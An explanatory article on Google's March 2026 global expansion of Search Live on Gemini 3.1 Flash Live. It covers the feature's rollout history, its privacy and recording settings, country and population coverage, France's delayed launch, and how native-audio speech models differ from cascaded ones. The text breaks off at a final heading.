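# The worldwide expansion of Google Search Live on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

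## Google Search and Search Live before March 2026

Search Live is a feature of Google Search that answers spoken questions aloud. Users can ask follow-up questions and turn on the phone's camera to ask about what it shows. The feature runs in the Google app on Android phones and iPhones. Google first let the public try it in June 2025, in the United States. On 26 March 2026, Google extended it to every language and location where it offers AI Mode, the part of Search that answers questions with AI-written text. This covered more than 200 countries and territories, according to Google's *Search Live is expanding globally*. At the time, Search Live ran on a new speech model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Google has since moved it to newer models, most recently Gemini 4 Live (Schwartz, *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*, 2 December 2026).

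Search Live had spread slowly, reaching two countries in nine months, while AI Mode had spread very fast. In March 2026, Google expanded Search Live to everywhere AI Mode was available.

### AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, with links to supporting web pages. Google first tested them in Search Labs, its opt-in programme of experiments. On 14 May 2024 it began releasing them to everyone in the United States, as Reid, Google's head of Search, announced in *Generative AI in Search* (2024). Google's systems show a summary only when they estimate that it will add something to the usual results, for instance when a question draws on a range of sources, according to the company's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). They may leave it out for breaking news, where up-to-the-minute accuracy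 matters most. By March 2025 Google counted more than a billion users of AI Overviews.

AI Mode gives a longer AI-written answer than an AI Overview, with links, and takes follow-up questions. Google introduced it in March 2025, in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, as a Labs experiment that began with paying subscribers. Early users had to open a separate tab to use AI Mode, whereas AI Overviews appear automatically on the results page.

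AI Mode uses a method called query fan-out, which splits one question into several searches that run at the same time. Google gave the example of someone asking how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat. AI Mode makes a plan, searches for the separate parts, adjusts the plan based on the results and combines them into one answer. The user can then ask what happens to the heart rate during deep sleep, and AI Mode continues from the first question. In another of Google's examples, a user compares cats and dogs and then asks which one lives longer, without naming either animal again.

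A conversation depends on this context, but Google warned early on that it may drop out after several follow-ups or carry over into a question that the user meant as a fresh start. Such errors are a small annoyance on a page, where the earlier questions stay visible, but probably a larger one in speech. Google also acknowledged that AI Mode could, in rare cases, confidently state something false, and said that it would generally show a plain list of links instead when its systems had little confidence in an answer.

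Google has since connected the two products more closely. In January 2026, it let mobile users ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with the context intact, as it announced in *Just ask anything*. 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) dates the change to 27 January.

Both products run on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Pichai and Hassabis presented the first generation in *Introducing Gemini* in December 2023, in three sizes called Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google trained these models from the start on several kinds of material, including text, images, audio and video, whereas the older practice was to train a separate component for each kind and join them afterwards. In the names of later models, the number marks the generation and a word such as Pro or Flash marks the type. Flash models are the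 faster and cheaper ones. The family has reached its fourth generation. On 13 October 2026, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* introduced the model of that name as Google's latest frontier model.

Search has mostly used customised versions of these models. AI Mode started in March 2025 on a custom Gemini 2.0, moved to a custom Gemini 2.5 in May and, according to 9to5Google, gained Gemini 3 at the end of that year. Google's test scores for the Gemini models available to outside developers therefore may not hold for the versions in Search.

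### Search Live, from demonstration to two countries

Google first demonstrated Search Live on 20 May 2025 at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search*, described it as a way to talk back and forth with Search about what the phone's camera sees. The live capabilities came from Project Astra, a Google research prototype of an assistant that works from a continuous stream of video and sound. Google said Labs users would get the feature within months, and in the meantime it opened AI Mode itself to everyone in the United States.

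The first public version was released on 18 June 2025 without the camera feature that had been central to the demonstration. In *Search Live*, Ma (2025) announced it as a voice feature, available only to people in the United States who had signed up for the AI Mode experiment in Labs. The user tapped a Live icon in the Google app, asked a question aloud and heard an AI-generated answer, while links to web pages appeared on the screen. In Ma's example, a traveller asks how to keep a linen dress from wrinkling in a suitcase, and then what to do if it wrinkles anyway. The conversation continued if the user switched to another app, and a transcript button let the user read the answer and continue by typing. The feature ran on a custom version of Gemini with voice capabilities and used the same query fan-out as AI Mode. Apart from the camera, the June trial already had most of the features that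 Google later released worldwide.

Google added camera input to Search Live in late July, still only for Labs users in the United States. *New ways to learn and explore with AI Mode in Search* describes how it worked through Google Lens, the company's visual search tool. The user opened Lens, tapped the Live icon and talked while pointing the phone at something. PPC Land dates the announcement to 29 July 2025.

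Google made Search Live generally available in the United States, in English, on 24 September 2025. Google's *5 ways to get real-time help by going Live with Search* announced that the feature no longer required Labs. Users could start with voice from the Live icon under the search bar and then add the camera, or start from Lens with the camera on by default. The dates of such releases are approximate because Google turns features on for users gradually. Android Authority's *Google Search Live is out of beta* (2025), written on the day of the release, notes that its reporter did not yet have the feature.

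Google's own posts date the first showing of Search Live to May 2025, its first trial to June and its general US release to September, but some later news reports give other dates. ARY News' *Google Search Live Expands Globally to Over 200 Countries* (2026) gives July 2025 as the original launch, and Singh (2025), in *Google's Search Live comes to India, AI Mode gets more languages*, also says the feature first appeared in the United States in July. Ma's announcement of 18 June rules that out. The error probably comes from the camera release at the end of July, since both reports describe Search Live as pointing a phone at things. Blockchain News gives September 2024, which cannot be right because Search Live is part of AI Mode, and Google did not introduce AI Mode until March 2025. It may be a slip for September 2025, the month of the general release.

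India was the first country outside the United States to get Search Live. Google announced the launch in *Supercharging Search for India* and planned to release the feature gradually over the following weeks, in English and Hindi. IANS's *Google AI mode rolls out in 7 new Indian languages* dates the announcement to 8 October 2025. The choice of India made commercial sense because, by Google's account, it had more users of both voice search and visual search than any other country, and Search Live combines the two.

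The last change to Search Live before 2026 updated its model without expanding its availability. On 12 December 2025, Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. Xu and Sainath wrote in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* that this brought native audio to Search Live for the first time. With native audio, a single model takes in and produces sound, without a separate transcription step or speech synthesiser. Search Live must therefore have worked differently during its first six months, though Ma's announcement had described the model only as a custom Gemini with advanced voice capabilities.

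For users, the noticeable change was the voice. Google promised more fluid and expressive answers in *You can now have more fluid and expressive conversations*, and 9to5Google's *Google updating Search Live with Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio* adds that users could slow the speech down by asking, which helps someone following instructions with both hands busy. Xu and Sainath reported that the model scored 71.5% on ComplexFuncBench Audio, which tests whether a model can call outside functions correctly over several steps, and that it followed developers' instructions 90% of the time, up from 84%. Function calling is relevant to search because a speech model uses it to fetch fresh information during a conversation. But these are Google's own results for the model as developers use it, and they do not measure the quality of Search Live's answers before or after the change.

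Google said it would finish rolling out this release to Search Live users in the United States within about a week, and did not mention India. Search Live may therefore have had different voices in the two countries for some time.

### How AI Mode reached 200 countries and territories

Search Live works inside AI Mode, so it could launch only where AI Mode was already available. For most of 2025 this did not limit its expansion in practice, because AI Mode was always available much more widely.

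India was also the first country to get AI Mode after the US release in May. Google ran a Labs trial there in June and opened AI Mode to everyone in the country, in English, from 8 July (Google, 2025). The United Kingdom followed during the summer. On 21 August, *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* (Stein, 2025) announced an expansion from these three countries to more than 180 others and territories. AI Mode worked only in English in the new locations, and The Decoder pointed out that Google had left out the countries of the European Union.

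Google began to address the language gap in September, when it added Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese to AI Mode (*AI Mode is now available in five new languages around the world*). PPC Land gives the date as 8 September.

The larger expansion came on 7 October 2025, when Budaraju (2025), in *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*, announced more than 35 new languages and more than 40 new countries and territories, many of them in Europe, for a total of over 200 countries and territories. Google repeated this figure for Search Live in March 2026. The figure is rounded. The three countries of early summer, the 180 or more of August and the 40 or more of October add up to at least 223 if none of them overlap. The total includes territories as well as states. The partial list in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Expands To 35 New Languages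 & 40 Countries* (2025) includes Bouvet Island, an uninhabited Norwegian territory in the South Atlantic.

The same report lists 43 languages that AI Mode supported after the October expansion, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. They include Bengali, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. The next day, Google presented these seven again as news for India, in the post that announced Search Live there. Indian users could then use AI Mode in those seven languages as well as English and Hindi, but Search Live only in English and Hindi. Google did not explain the difference. The whole reason may be that understanding and producing speech in a language requires more than reading and writing it.

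AI Mode's lead over Search Live in language coverage grew over the winter. On 18 February 2026, Google added 53 languages to AI Mode, from Afrikaans and Akan to Yoruba and Zulu. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Works In 53 New Languages* (2026) reproduces the full list, which then had 98 entries, again with some languages counted twice because they have two scripts. The update added no languages to Search Live. Google's *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026), published the day after the worldwide launch, still lists English and Hindi as the languages in which the feature had started in India.

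In early March 2026, AI Mode was available in more than 200 countries and territories and in just under 100 languages, while Search Live was available in the United States in English and in India in English and Hindi. A Tamil speaker in Chennai could type questions and read answers in Tamil in AI Mode, but had to speak English or Hindi in Search Live.

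## What Search Live is and how it differs from Gemini Live, voice search and Google Lens

A Search Live session is a spoken conversation inside AI Mode. It begins when the user taps the Live icon and ends when they tap Exit. The microphone stays on unless the user mutes it, so they can ask follow-up questions without touching the phone. The camera is optional. Several other Google products do part of this: Gemini Live (the spoken conversation feature of the Gemini assistant app), voice search, the microphone button in AI Mode, and Google Lens.

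### The course of a session

Google's help page *Have a real-time conversation with Live in Search* gives the steps for Android phones as of March 2026. Users can start Live from the search bar or Lens, or they can tap Live in AI Mode to continue a typed conversation by voice.

The user hears each answer and sees its links on the screen. Schwartz reported that the newer Gemini 4 Live is adding visual output to the speech. The user can tap the Wave button to stop an answer, then add a detail or change the subject. Google describes only this button for interrupting, so it is unclear from the instructions whether speaking over the answer also stops it. Mute turns off the microphone but leaves the session open, which helps if someone else in the room starts talking. The Video button turns the camera on and off.

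The transcript button ends the spoken conversation and opens it as a written thread in AI Mode. The thread also goes into AI Mode history, where the user can return to it days later.

### In the background and on a locked phone

A Search Live conversation can continue while the user is in another app or the phone is locked, but only if the user has turned on "Continue in background" in Search Live's settings and allowed Search Live notifications on the phone. Without the background setting, the conversation ends as soon as the user leaves the app or locks the screen. While a conversation runs in the background, the user can mute the microphone, interrupt an answer or end the session from a notification, which they may have to expand first if the phone is locked.

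The camera switches off when the user leaves the Google app or the screen locks, and it stays off until they tap Video again. This keeps people from filming by accident with a phone in a pocket. The microphone does not switch off this way, so a user who forgets about the session may leave it on.

A background session is audio only. The links appear on the Search Live screen, so the user hears each answer without seeing its sources. That hardly matters for a question about packing a suitcase, but someone who asks about wiring a lamp would do well to return to the app and open the links before acting on the answer.

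### Search Live and four similar products

The table compares the five products as Google's help pages describe them. Search Services History, in the last column, is the account setting that has been replacing Web & App Activity for Google Search since mid-2026.

| Product | Input | Output | Memory of earlier turns | Web links | Where Google keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Live | Open microphone; live camera optional | Speech | Yes, and the user can resume later | Yes, on the screen | AI Mode history and Search Services History |
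| Gemini Live | Open microphone; live camera or phone screen optional | Speech, with optional captions and highlights on the camera picture | Yes, and the user can resume later | Not a listed part of a session | Gemini Apps Activity |
| Voice search | One spoken query | A page of results | None listed | Yes | Search Services History |
| Microphone in AI Mode | One spoken question for each tap | AI-written text | Yes, and the user can resume later | Yes | AI Mode history and Search Services History |
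| Google Lens | A picture, with an optional question | An AI Overview and other results | None listed for Lens itself | Yes | Search Services History |

In its March 2026 announcement, Google used installing a shelving unit as its example of when to turn on the camera. The same job shows how the five products differ. Suppose someone has half-built a shelf, has two kinds of bracket left, and wants to ask "Which bracket goes where?" and then "Which way up?"

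With Search Live, someone assembling a shelf can lean the phone against a box, turn on the camera and ask a question. They hear an answer and see links, which might include the manufacturer's instructions. They can then hold a bracket against the shelf and ask which way up it goes. That short question is enough because Search Live has the earlier exchange and a current picture. If they lock the phone between the two questions, the conversation continues without the picture, so they have to describe the bracket.

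Gemini Live would handle the two questions in much the same way. Both products hold spoken conversations, accept live video and run on Gemini models. But Gemini Live is part of an assistant and can do more than answer questions. Google announced in its August 2025 post *Gemini Live* that the product could highlight objects in the camera picture, such as the right tool in a toolbox, so it could presumably mark the right bracket too. It could also add items to a shopping list in Google Keep, such as a replacement for a missing bolt.

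Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* describes further differences. Gemini Live users can share the phone's screen as well as the camera, so the shelf builder could open the instructions as a document and ask about the diagram. They can interrupt an answer by talking. Captions are available during the conversation, whereas Search Live's transcript button ends the conversation. The Guided Vision option gives spoken cues for tasks such as reading a small label. Google does not list web links as part of a Gemini Live session, although some Gemini answers draw on Search results. Search Live therefore better suits someone who wants to find and check the manufacturer's instructions.

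Voice search is much simpler. The user taps the microphone in the Google app and speaks one query, such as "What's 16 ounces in pounds?", an example from Google's help page. Speech recognition turns the query into text, and Search handles it as if the user had typed it. The shelf builder cannot show the brackets this way, and "Which bracket goes where?" is useless as a query without a picture. They would have to name the shelf's make and model, then open a result and read it. For the second question, they would tap the microphone again and probably have to repeat the make and model.

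The microphone in AI Mode is closer to Search Live, because AI Mode keeps the context of the conversation. The user taps the microphone, asks a question and reads a written answer with links. According to Google's instructions, the user taps the microphone again for every follow-up, which is the main practical difference from Search Live. The shelf builder could upload a photo of the brackets, ask about it and then ask "Which way up?" without explaining the first question again. After moving a bracket, though, they might need to take another photo. The written instructions stay on the screen, which may be more useful than a voice for a job with eight steps.

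With Google Lens, the user points the camera, holds down the shutter button and asks the question aloud. When they let go, Lens submits the captured frame and a transcript of the question and returns an AI Overview, according to 9to5Google's *Google Lens streamlines voice input and tests video search*. Wang explains in *5 ways to search what you see with Google Lens* that the answer includes links to web pages. This works well for the first question if both brackets and the shelf are in the frame. For the second, the shelf builder can take a new picture and ask again, or tap Live and continue in Search Live.

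A single frame is also a limit for anything that moves, because it captures only one moment. When Search Live became generally available in the United States, Google suggested using it to ask about the reactions as they happened during the "elephant toothpaste" experiment, a school demonstration that produces a column of foam.

### Transcripts and their deletion

If the user's history setting is on, Google saves a transcript of each Search Live conversation. The user can delete one thread or all threads from AI Mode history. They can also delete the entries in My Activity, the page that shows what Google has saved about their use of its services.

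After a user deletes a thread from AI Mode history, it may stay visible in My Activity for up to 24 hours. A search that begins with an AI Overview and continues in AI Mode can leave two entries, so deleting the AI Mode thread leaves the original search in place. Someone who reaches Live this way may have to delete both.

When Search Live expanded worldwide in March 2026, Web & App Activity controlled this history. People could use AI Mode with the setting off, but they could not return to earlier conversations. Google then began moving Search to a separate setting, Search Services History, which also covers Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. Android Authority reported the change on 27 May 2026. Google rolled it out over several months, and each account stayed on Web & App Activity until it received the new settings.

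When a user turns the new setting off, Google stops saving new activity to the account and stops using it to train generative AI models, unless the user sends feedback, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. Google may still use recent searches temporarily to give relevant results, and it still collects data that it does not associate with the account. It does not specify how long "temporarily" is. For Gemini Live, Google keeps chats for up to 72 hours when the equivalent setting is off, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

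Turning the setting off does not delete existing history, which stays until the user deletes it or it reaches the age they have chosen for automatic deletion. Users can also choose to keep it indefinitely.

### Recordings of voice and camera

A recording contains the speaker's voice and any background sound, and may show the inside of someone's home, while a transcript contains only the words. In 2026, Google changed its rules for recordings more than its rules for transcripts.

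At the time of the worldwide expansion, Google's *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity* described an option to save voice recordings from spoken interactions with Search, Google Assistant and Maps, which was off unless the user turned it on. The page did not mention Search Live by name, but the option probably applied to it because Search Live is part of Search.

Google's handling of camera footage was less clear. *Manage your Visual Search History in your Web & App Activity* describes a separate option for pictures, also off by default. The option covered images from Lens, Circle to Search (which searches for something on the phone's screen) and a few other tools. The list does not include Search Live, and the rules mention images but not video. Google therefore did not say whether it stored Search Live's camera footage in March 2026, or which setting would have applied.

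Search Services History has one option, Save Media, for images, files, audio and video. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* lists Search Live recordings as an example of what Save Media covers. Google told users by email that Save Media would be on for everyone whose Web & App Activity was on at the time of the change. The email did not mention the old choices about audio and pictures. As far as these documents show, a person who had never agreed to have voice recordings saved would now have them saved unless they switched Save Media off.

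Google told people about this by email, and some users also saw a notice on their phones. In June 2026, 9to5Google's *New Google Search setting saves images and audio you upload* described a notice that appeared during an ordinary Circle to Search query and had a button that led to the settings.

Search Live recordings probably now include camera footage, because Google lists video among the media it saves and includes Search Live among its examples of "audio/video recordings". But Google does not confirm this explicitly or say whether it keeps the whole video or only some frames. It is more specific about Gemini Live, telling users that a video icon in their activity marks a conversation with saved camera frames. Search Live users can check what was saved in My Activity, where Google says they can find and delete their recordings.

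When a user turns off Save Media, Google stops adding recordings to their history but continues to save transcripts as long as Search Services History is on. Earlier recordings remain, and Google may continue to use them to improve its technology until the user deletes them, according to its help page about saved media. 9to5Google wrote in June that images would not be stored at all with the option off, but Google commits only to not saving media to the user's history. It still uses the media to answer the question and to help keep its services safe, and it does not say how long it holds the media for those purposes.

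### Training and human review

Google uses saved Search history, including transcripts and saved media, to develop its services and train generative AI models. Before training, it disconnects the data from the user's account and applies filters meant to remove identifying and sensitive information. It keeps training data for up to four years, and once it has selected a recording for training, it can keep that copy for the full period even if the user deletes the original. A user who objects to training should change the setting before using Search Live, because deleting conversations afterwards may be too late.

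It is hard to judge how well the filters protect a speaker. Removing a name or phone number from a transcript is fairly straightforward, but a voice, a face or a letter in view of the camera can also identify a person. Google's help pages do not explain how the filters handle these.

Human reviewers, including staff of outside companies that work for Google, also see some of the saved history. They judge whether AI answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google also uses human review to find violations of its terms. It lists search queries and AI responses as examples of what reviewers see. It does not mention Search Live transcripts, but they are part of the same history, and Google makes no exception for them.

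Google has a stricter rule for recordings, promising to ask for permission before it shares a user's media with outside reviewers to improve its models. Under the old voice and audio option, once a user had agreed to let Google save audio, trained reviewers could listen to samples and transcribe them, and Google described no second request for permission. The 2026 change made it easier for Google to save recordings and train models on them, but added a permission step before outside reviewers can hear them.

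Several of these limits don't apply to feedback. When a user reports a problem with a Search Live answer, Google receives the user's comment, the transcript of the conversation and its search results. Google may use feedback for training even if the user has turned history off. Someone who has discussed a medical problem with Search Live may want to consider this before reporting a wrong answer.

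School and university accounts follow different rules. Google does not use their Search Services History to train generative AI models. If the administrator is in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, these accounts are not due to get the new settings until 2027, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*.

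*The most dangerous change in Google's privacy policies newly announced*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, objected that Google would save images and other media from searches and train AI on them unless people had turned the settings off. That is accurate for people who had Web & App Activity on. 9to5Google was less concerned, and found it somewhat reassuring that people could stop Google from saving media, or delete it, without losing their text history. That is fair, but these controls help only the people who know about them, and many users never open their privacy settings.

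Google could have chosen a different default for Search Live, as it did for Gemini Live. For adults, Google saves Gemini Live's transcripts, audio and video by default and uses the transcripts to improve its services. It does not use the audio, video or shared screens for this purpose unless the user turns on a separate option. If the person with the half-built shelf asks the same question in both apps with the camera on, Google may train its models on the recording from Search Live but not on the one from Gemini Live. This assumes that their Web & App Activity was on when the new settings arrived and that they haven't changed any settings since.

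## What "worldwide" covered

In March 2026, Google extended Search Live to "all languages and locations where AI Mode is available", an expansion it described as global. About a fifth of the world's population was excluded because they lived in places without AI Mode, most of them in mainland China. France was also excluded, because Google had held back its AI search features there during a long dispute over payments to news publishers.

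### The tests, the false start and the launch

In early March 2026, Google's help page still listed Search Live as available only in the United States and India, but some people in Japan already had it. Jetstream Blog's *Google Confirms Launch of “Google Search Live” in Japan* (2026) reported that the feature had appeared on several of the writer's Google accounts, where the Live icon had replaced the musical note that starts a song search. Despite the headline, the article describes a limited test on particular accounts, not a general release.

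On 18 March, Engadget reported that Search Live was expanding to every place with AI Mode. A few hours later Google retracted the news and apologised for a "miscommunication". It said Search Live was still available only in the United States and India and that it was testing the feature in other markets, which fits the sightings in Japan. Engadget changed the headline to *Google is testing Search Live in more markets* but left the original article below the correction. That article already gave the figure of more than 200 countries and territories and named Gemini 3.1 Flash as the new model, so Google had probably settled the plan by then and released the news too early, though it did not explain the delay.

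The actual launch came eight days later, on 26 March. Liza Ma, Google's Director of Product Management for Search, announced it, as she had announced the first public trial in June 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), Sabrina Geremia, the head of Google Canada, confirmed the same day that Canadians could use Search Live in English and French. heise online's *Google makes its AI function „Search Live“ available worldwide* reported that Search Live had arrived in Germany.

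Google also brought Live Translate, a feature of Google Translate, to iPhones. It lets users hear a translation of another person's speech through headphones. It works with any headphones and in more than 70 languages, according to Engadget's *Google begins rolling out Search Live globally*. France, which did not get Search Live, is among the countries heise online lists for Live Translate. Since Google released this new speech product in France, and Search Live already worked in French in Canada, the obstacle in France was specific to search.

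### Google's list of countries and territories

Google's help page lists the places where AI Mode is available. The version from late June 2026, three months after the launch, has 235 entries. The list in March may have differed slightly.

The list includes 188 of the 193 United Nations member states, all but China, Cuba, France, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan have their own entries, so China's absence applies only to the mainland. Google gives no reasons on the page. China is probably missing because its authorities block Google Search, and Cuba, Iran and North Korea because the United States has broad sanctions against them.

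Some of the other 47 entries are places whose statehood is disputed or only partly recognised, such as Kosovo and Palestine, and many are overseas territories, such as Bermuda and Guam. The Canary Islands have their own entry although they are part of Spain, which is also on the list. The list also includes Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands, which belong to Australia. Most of these entries have their own codes in the international standard for country codes. Google probably started from a list of that kind and removed the places where it was not offering AI Mode.

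Google's list includes none of France's overseas territories, from Guadeloupe in the Caribbean to New Caledonia in the Pacific. It includes St. Maarten, the Dutch part of the Caribbean island of Saint Martin, but not the French part. Monaco, whose only land border is with France, is on the list.

Google lists countries and languages separately and does not show which languages work where. Taken literally, its claim means that every AI Mode language works in Search Live in every listed country.

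Google promised wider availability for Search Live than it gives some other AI Mode features. The same help page has a second list for Gemini 3 Pro, a more powerful model that users can select in AI Mode. That list has about 120 entries, none of them a European Union member state, and Google offers the model in the listed places only in English.

### How many people live in the listed places

The number of countries and territories is a poor guide to how many people a product can reach. Google's total counts India, which has almost 1.5 billion people, the same as Antarctica or Tokelau, a group of Pacific atolls with about 2,600 inhabitants.

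Population is a better measure. The simplest method is to subtract the population of the missing places from the world total. The table uses rounded 2025 projections from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*.

| Missing from the list in June 2026 | Population in millions |
|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1,416 |
| Iran | 92 |
| France, with its overseas territories | 70 |
| North Korea | 27 |
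| Cuba | 11 |
| Total | 1,616 |

In the same projections, the world population is about 8,232 million. Subtracting 1,616 million leaves 6,616 million, or 80% of the world. Mainland China accounts for almost nine-tenths of the population subtracted. Adding all of France would raise the share only to 81%.

India and the United States, which already had Search Live, together have about 1.81 billion people, or 22% of the world population. So although the expansion increased the number of places with Search Live more than a hundredfold, the number of people living in them grew less than fourfold.

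These figures are upper limits because they include babies, people without a smartphone and people who speak none of the supported languages. They also count everyone in India as covered before the expansion, although Search Live worked there only in English and Hindi. Google has not published how many people use Search Live in each country.

### Why France had to wait

AI Mode spread to much of Europe in October 2025, including Germany, Italy and Spain, but not to France. Nick Fox, Google's Senior Vice President of Knowledge and Information, wrote on X on 8 October that "regulatory uncertainty in France" had made it much harder to launch AI Overviews and AI Mode there, and could not say when they would arrive (post reproduced in Thurrott, 2025). PPC Land (2026) is therefore wrong to write in its report on the French launch that no Google statement had confirmed France's exclusion.

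Fox did not name the rules, but French news reports connected the delay to neighbouring rights, which are similar to copyright but belong to a work's publisher rather than its author. *Google transforme son moteur de recherche en France* (Manceau, 2026) explains that a 2019 French law requires platforms to negotiate payment with press publishers for using their material. The law implemented an EU copyright directive, and France has enforced it more actively than any other European country, according to PPC Land.

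In March 2024, the French competition authority fined Google 250 million euros for breaking commitments it had made to the authority about how it would negotiate with publishers. Part of the case concerned Bard, Google's AI chatbot at the time, because Google had used press content for it without telling the publishers.

AI Overviews and AI Mode also raised the legal question of whether neighbouring rights cover AI answers. Ordinary search results show short extracts from an article, whereas an AI answer combines information from several articles in new words. When AI Mode launched in France, no French court or regulator had decided the question, according to PPC Land. If neighbouring rights do cover AI answers, Google might owe publishers money for them. Google was also still bound by its commitments to an authority that had recently fined it.

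Three French trade bodies for online publishing and digital marketing, CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, also wrote in their joint statement *Déploiement d’AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) that Google's commitments had very probably delayed the two features by several months. These organisations strongly oppose the way Google launched AI search, so their broad agreement with Google about the cause of the delay makes that explanation more credible.

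In May 2026, someone travelling in France asked in Google's help forum why AI Overviews had disappeared. A product expert there replied that Google adjusts results to the user's physical location, regardless of the account's home country. If Search Live followed the same rule while it was not yet available in France, a German tourist would have lost access on entering the country, and a Parisian could have used it on a trip to Brussels.

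### The French launch in July 2026

The first public sign of a change came on 29 June 2026, when the newspaper Ouest-France revealed that Google planned to release AI Overviews in France that summer (Imperatrice, *Adieu les sites web*, 2026). Clubic's *Google va faire entrer son moteur de recherche dans l'ère d'AI Overviews* (2026) gave 23 September as the latest date.

In early July, Google wrote to French publishers that AI summaries would count towards their payments for neighbouring rights. By then, it had agreements with 450 French news publishers. Both details come from Shopifreaks' *Google brings AI Overviews and AI Mode to France* (2026), which summarises a report by the news agency AFP. On 20 July, Google published instructions for a new setting that let website owners keep their pages out of its AI answers without losing their place in ordinary results.

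Google released AI Overviews and AI Mode in France two days later, at 7 a.m. on 22 July. It had not announced the date, and CPA, GESTE and SPIIL complained that publishers had found out at the same time as everyone else.

Sébastien Missoffe, the managing director of Google France, said there had been regulatory obstacles but Google believed they were gone. Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026) quotes the remark, which does not identify the obstacles or explain how they disappeared. The visible changes, the offer of payment and the new setting, both came from Google. Google developed the setting to comply with an order from the British competition regulator, rather than for France.

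The three French publishers' trade bodies saw no significant improvement in Google's guarantees. PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic* (2026) reports that a complaint followed twenty days after the launch. Google replied that it had told publishers how it would compensate them (Hirst, 2026). It was still unresolved whether AI answers fall under neighbouring rights. The delay therefore seems to have been caused less by a ban than by a legal risk that Google was unwilling to take in October 2025 but accepted the following July.

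Search Live very probably came to France with AI Mode. *Google lance aujourd'hui la plus grosse révolution de son histoire* (Boero, 2026), published on the morning of the launch, lists it among the features Google was activating. Sortiraparis describes a live search that answers questions about what the phone is filming, which matches Search Live. Google's promise in March also implies that France would get Search Live once it had AI Mode. But neither article reports a test of the feature on a French phone, and Manceau mentions only that AI Mode accepts text, voice and images.

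People in France therefore waited almost four months longer than people in neighbouring countries. The date for France's overseas territories is less certain, because the news coverage refers simply to France. Sortiraparis called the country the last major exception in the world, which overlooks mainland China.

### Age, device and account

Before the expansion, Google restricted Search Live to people aged 18 and over, so living in a listed country was not always enough to get access. Google's March announcement did not mention age, so it is unclear whether this limit still applies.

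Google has become less strict about age in AI Mode itself. It allows people aged 13 and over to join the AI Mode experiment in Search Labs, and its help page tells parents how to manage history settings for a supervised child's account. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested Google's AI search features between May and July 2026 using supervised accounts, including one set up for an 11-year-old. Its report, *Google Search* (2026), says that parents had no setting to allow Google Search without AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that blocking google.com altogether also removes ordinary search.

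These tests do not show that children can use Search Live. Google still requires users to be at least 18 for some parts of AI Mode, including personalised answers and image generation with Gemini 3 Pro, so it may well have kept the limit for live conversations too. If so, excluding the roughly two billion people under 18 in the listed places reduces the estimate of eligible people from 6.6 billion to about 4.6 billion.

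Search Live also requires a phone, whereas AI Mode works in a web browser on a computer too. heise online expected Google to bring Search Live to smart glasses.

The type of account can matter too. AI Mode was at first limited to personal Google accounts. In July 2025, Google opened it to US Workspace accounts, which people use through an employer or other organisation, according to PPC Land's *Google extends AI Mode to Workspace accounts in the US* (2025). The March announcement did not mention Workspace. An organisation's administrator can turn off search history for its accounts.

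Even people who met all these conditions may not have had Search Live on 26 March. Engadget wrote that Google began releasing it that day, and the announcement gave no date for completing the rollout. When AI Mode expanded in October 2025, Google expected the release to take about another week, and the French launch was also due to take several days.

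## How Gemini 3.1 Flash Live holds a spoken conversation

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model that ran Search Live at its worldwide expansion, takes in speech and produces speech without turning the question into text. In tests of the version for outside developers, it began to answer after about one second on its fastest setting and about three seconds on its most careful one. It made seven times as many reasoning errors on the fastest setting as on the most careful one. Google has not published which setting Search Live used.

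### The cascade and native audio

Older voice assistants mostly used a cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, a text model generates a reply from the transcript, and a speech synthesiser converts the reply to audio. The text model receives only words, so it loses most of what the speaker's tone added. For example, someone might hold up a shelf bracket and say "This is the right one" with a rising pitch, meaning it as a question. If the transcript lacks the question mark, the text model may simply agree. The text model also cannot check the audio if the recogniser transcribes "bracket" as "racket".

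With native audio, one model receives the sound itself, so pitch, pace and hesitation can affect the answer. Wu and Ding (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, wrote that the model recognised pitch and pace better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, and adjusted its replies better to a frustrated or confused speaker. They were describing a Google product for business customer service, and gave no scores for either ability. The model lacked affective dialogue, an option that adapts the style of a reply to the speaker's tone, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* told developers to remove it from their code when they moved to the new model.

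The main drawback of native audio is that it is harder to inspect. In a cascade, developers can read the text passed between the steps. After a wrong answer, they can check whether the recogniser transcribed the question wrongly or the text model gave a bad answer, and they can block a bad sentence before the synthesiser speaks it. A native audio model has no such intermediate text. The Live API, Google's interface for outside developers, can supply transcripts of both sides of a conversation, but it produces them in addition to the audio. A correct transcript therefore doesn't prove that the model interpreted the speech correctly. The same is probably true of the transcripts in Search Live.

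Native audio models have also been less capable than text models. Daily's *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases* gives this as the most important reason most commercial voice agents still used text models at the time. In Daily's test of long conversations, OpenAI's speech model GPT Realtime passed 86.7% of the time and its text model GPT-4.1 passed 94.9%. Daily sells infrastructure for voice applications, and both models are now old, but the comparison explains why developers did not all switch to native audio as soon as it became available.

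### From the user's voice to the first word

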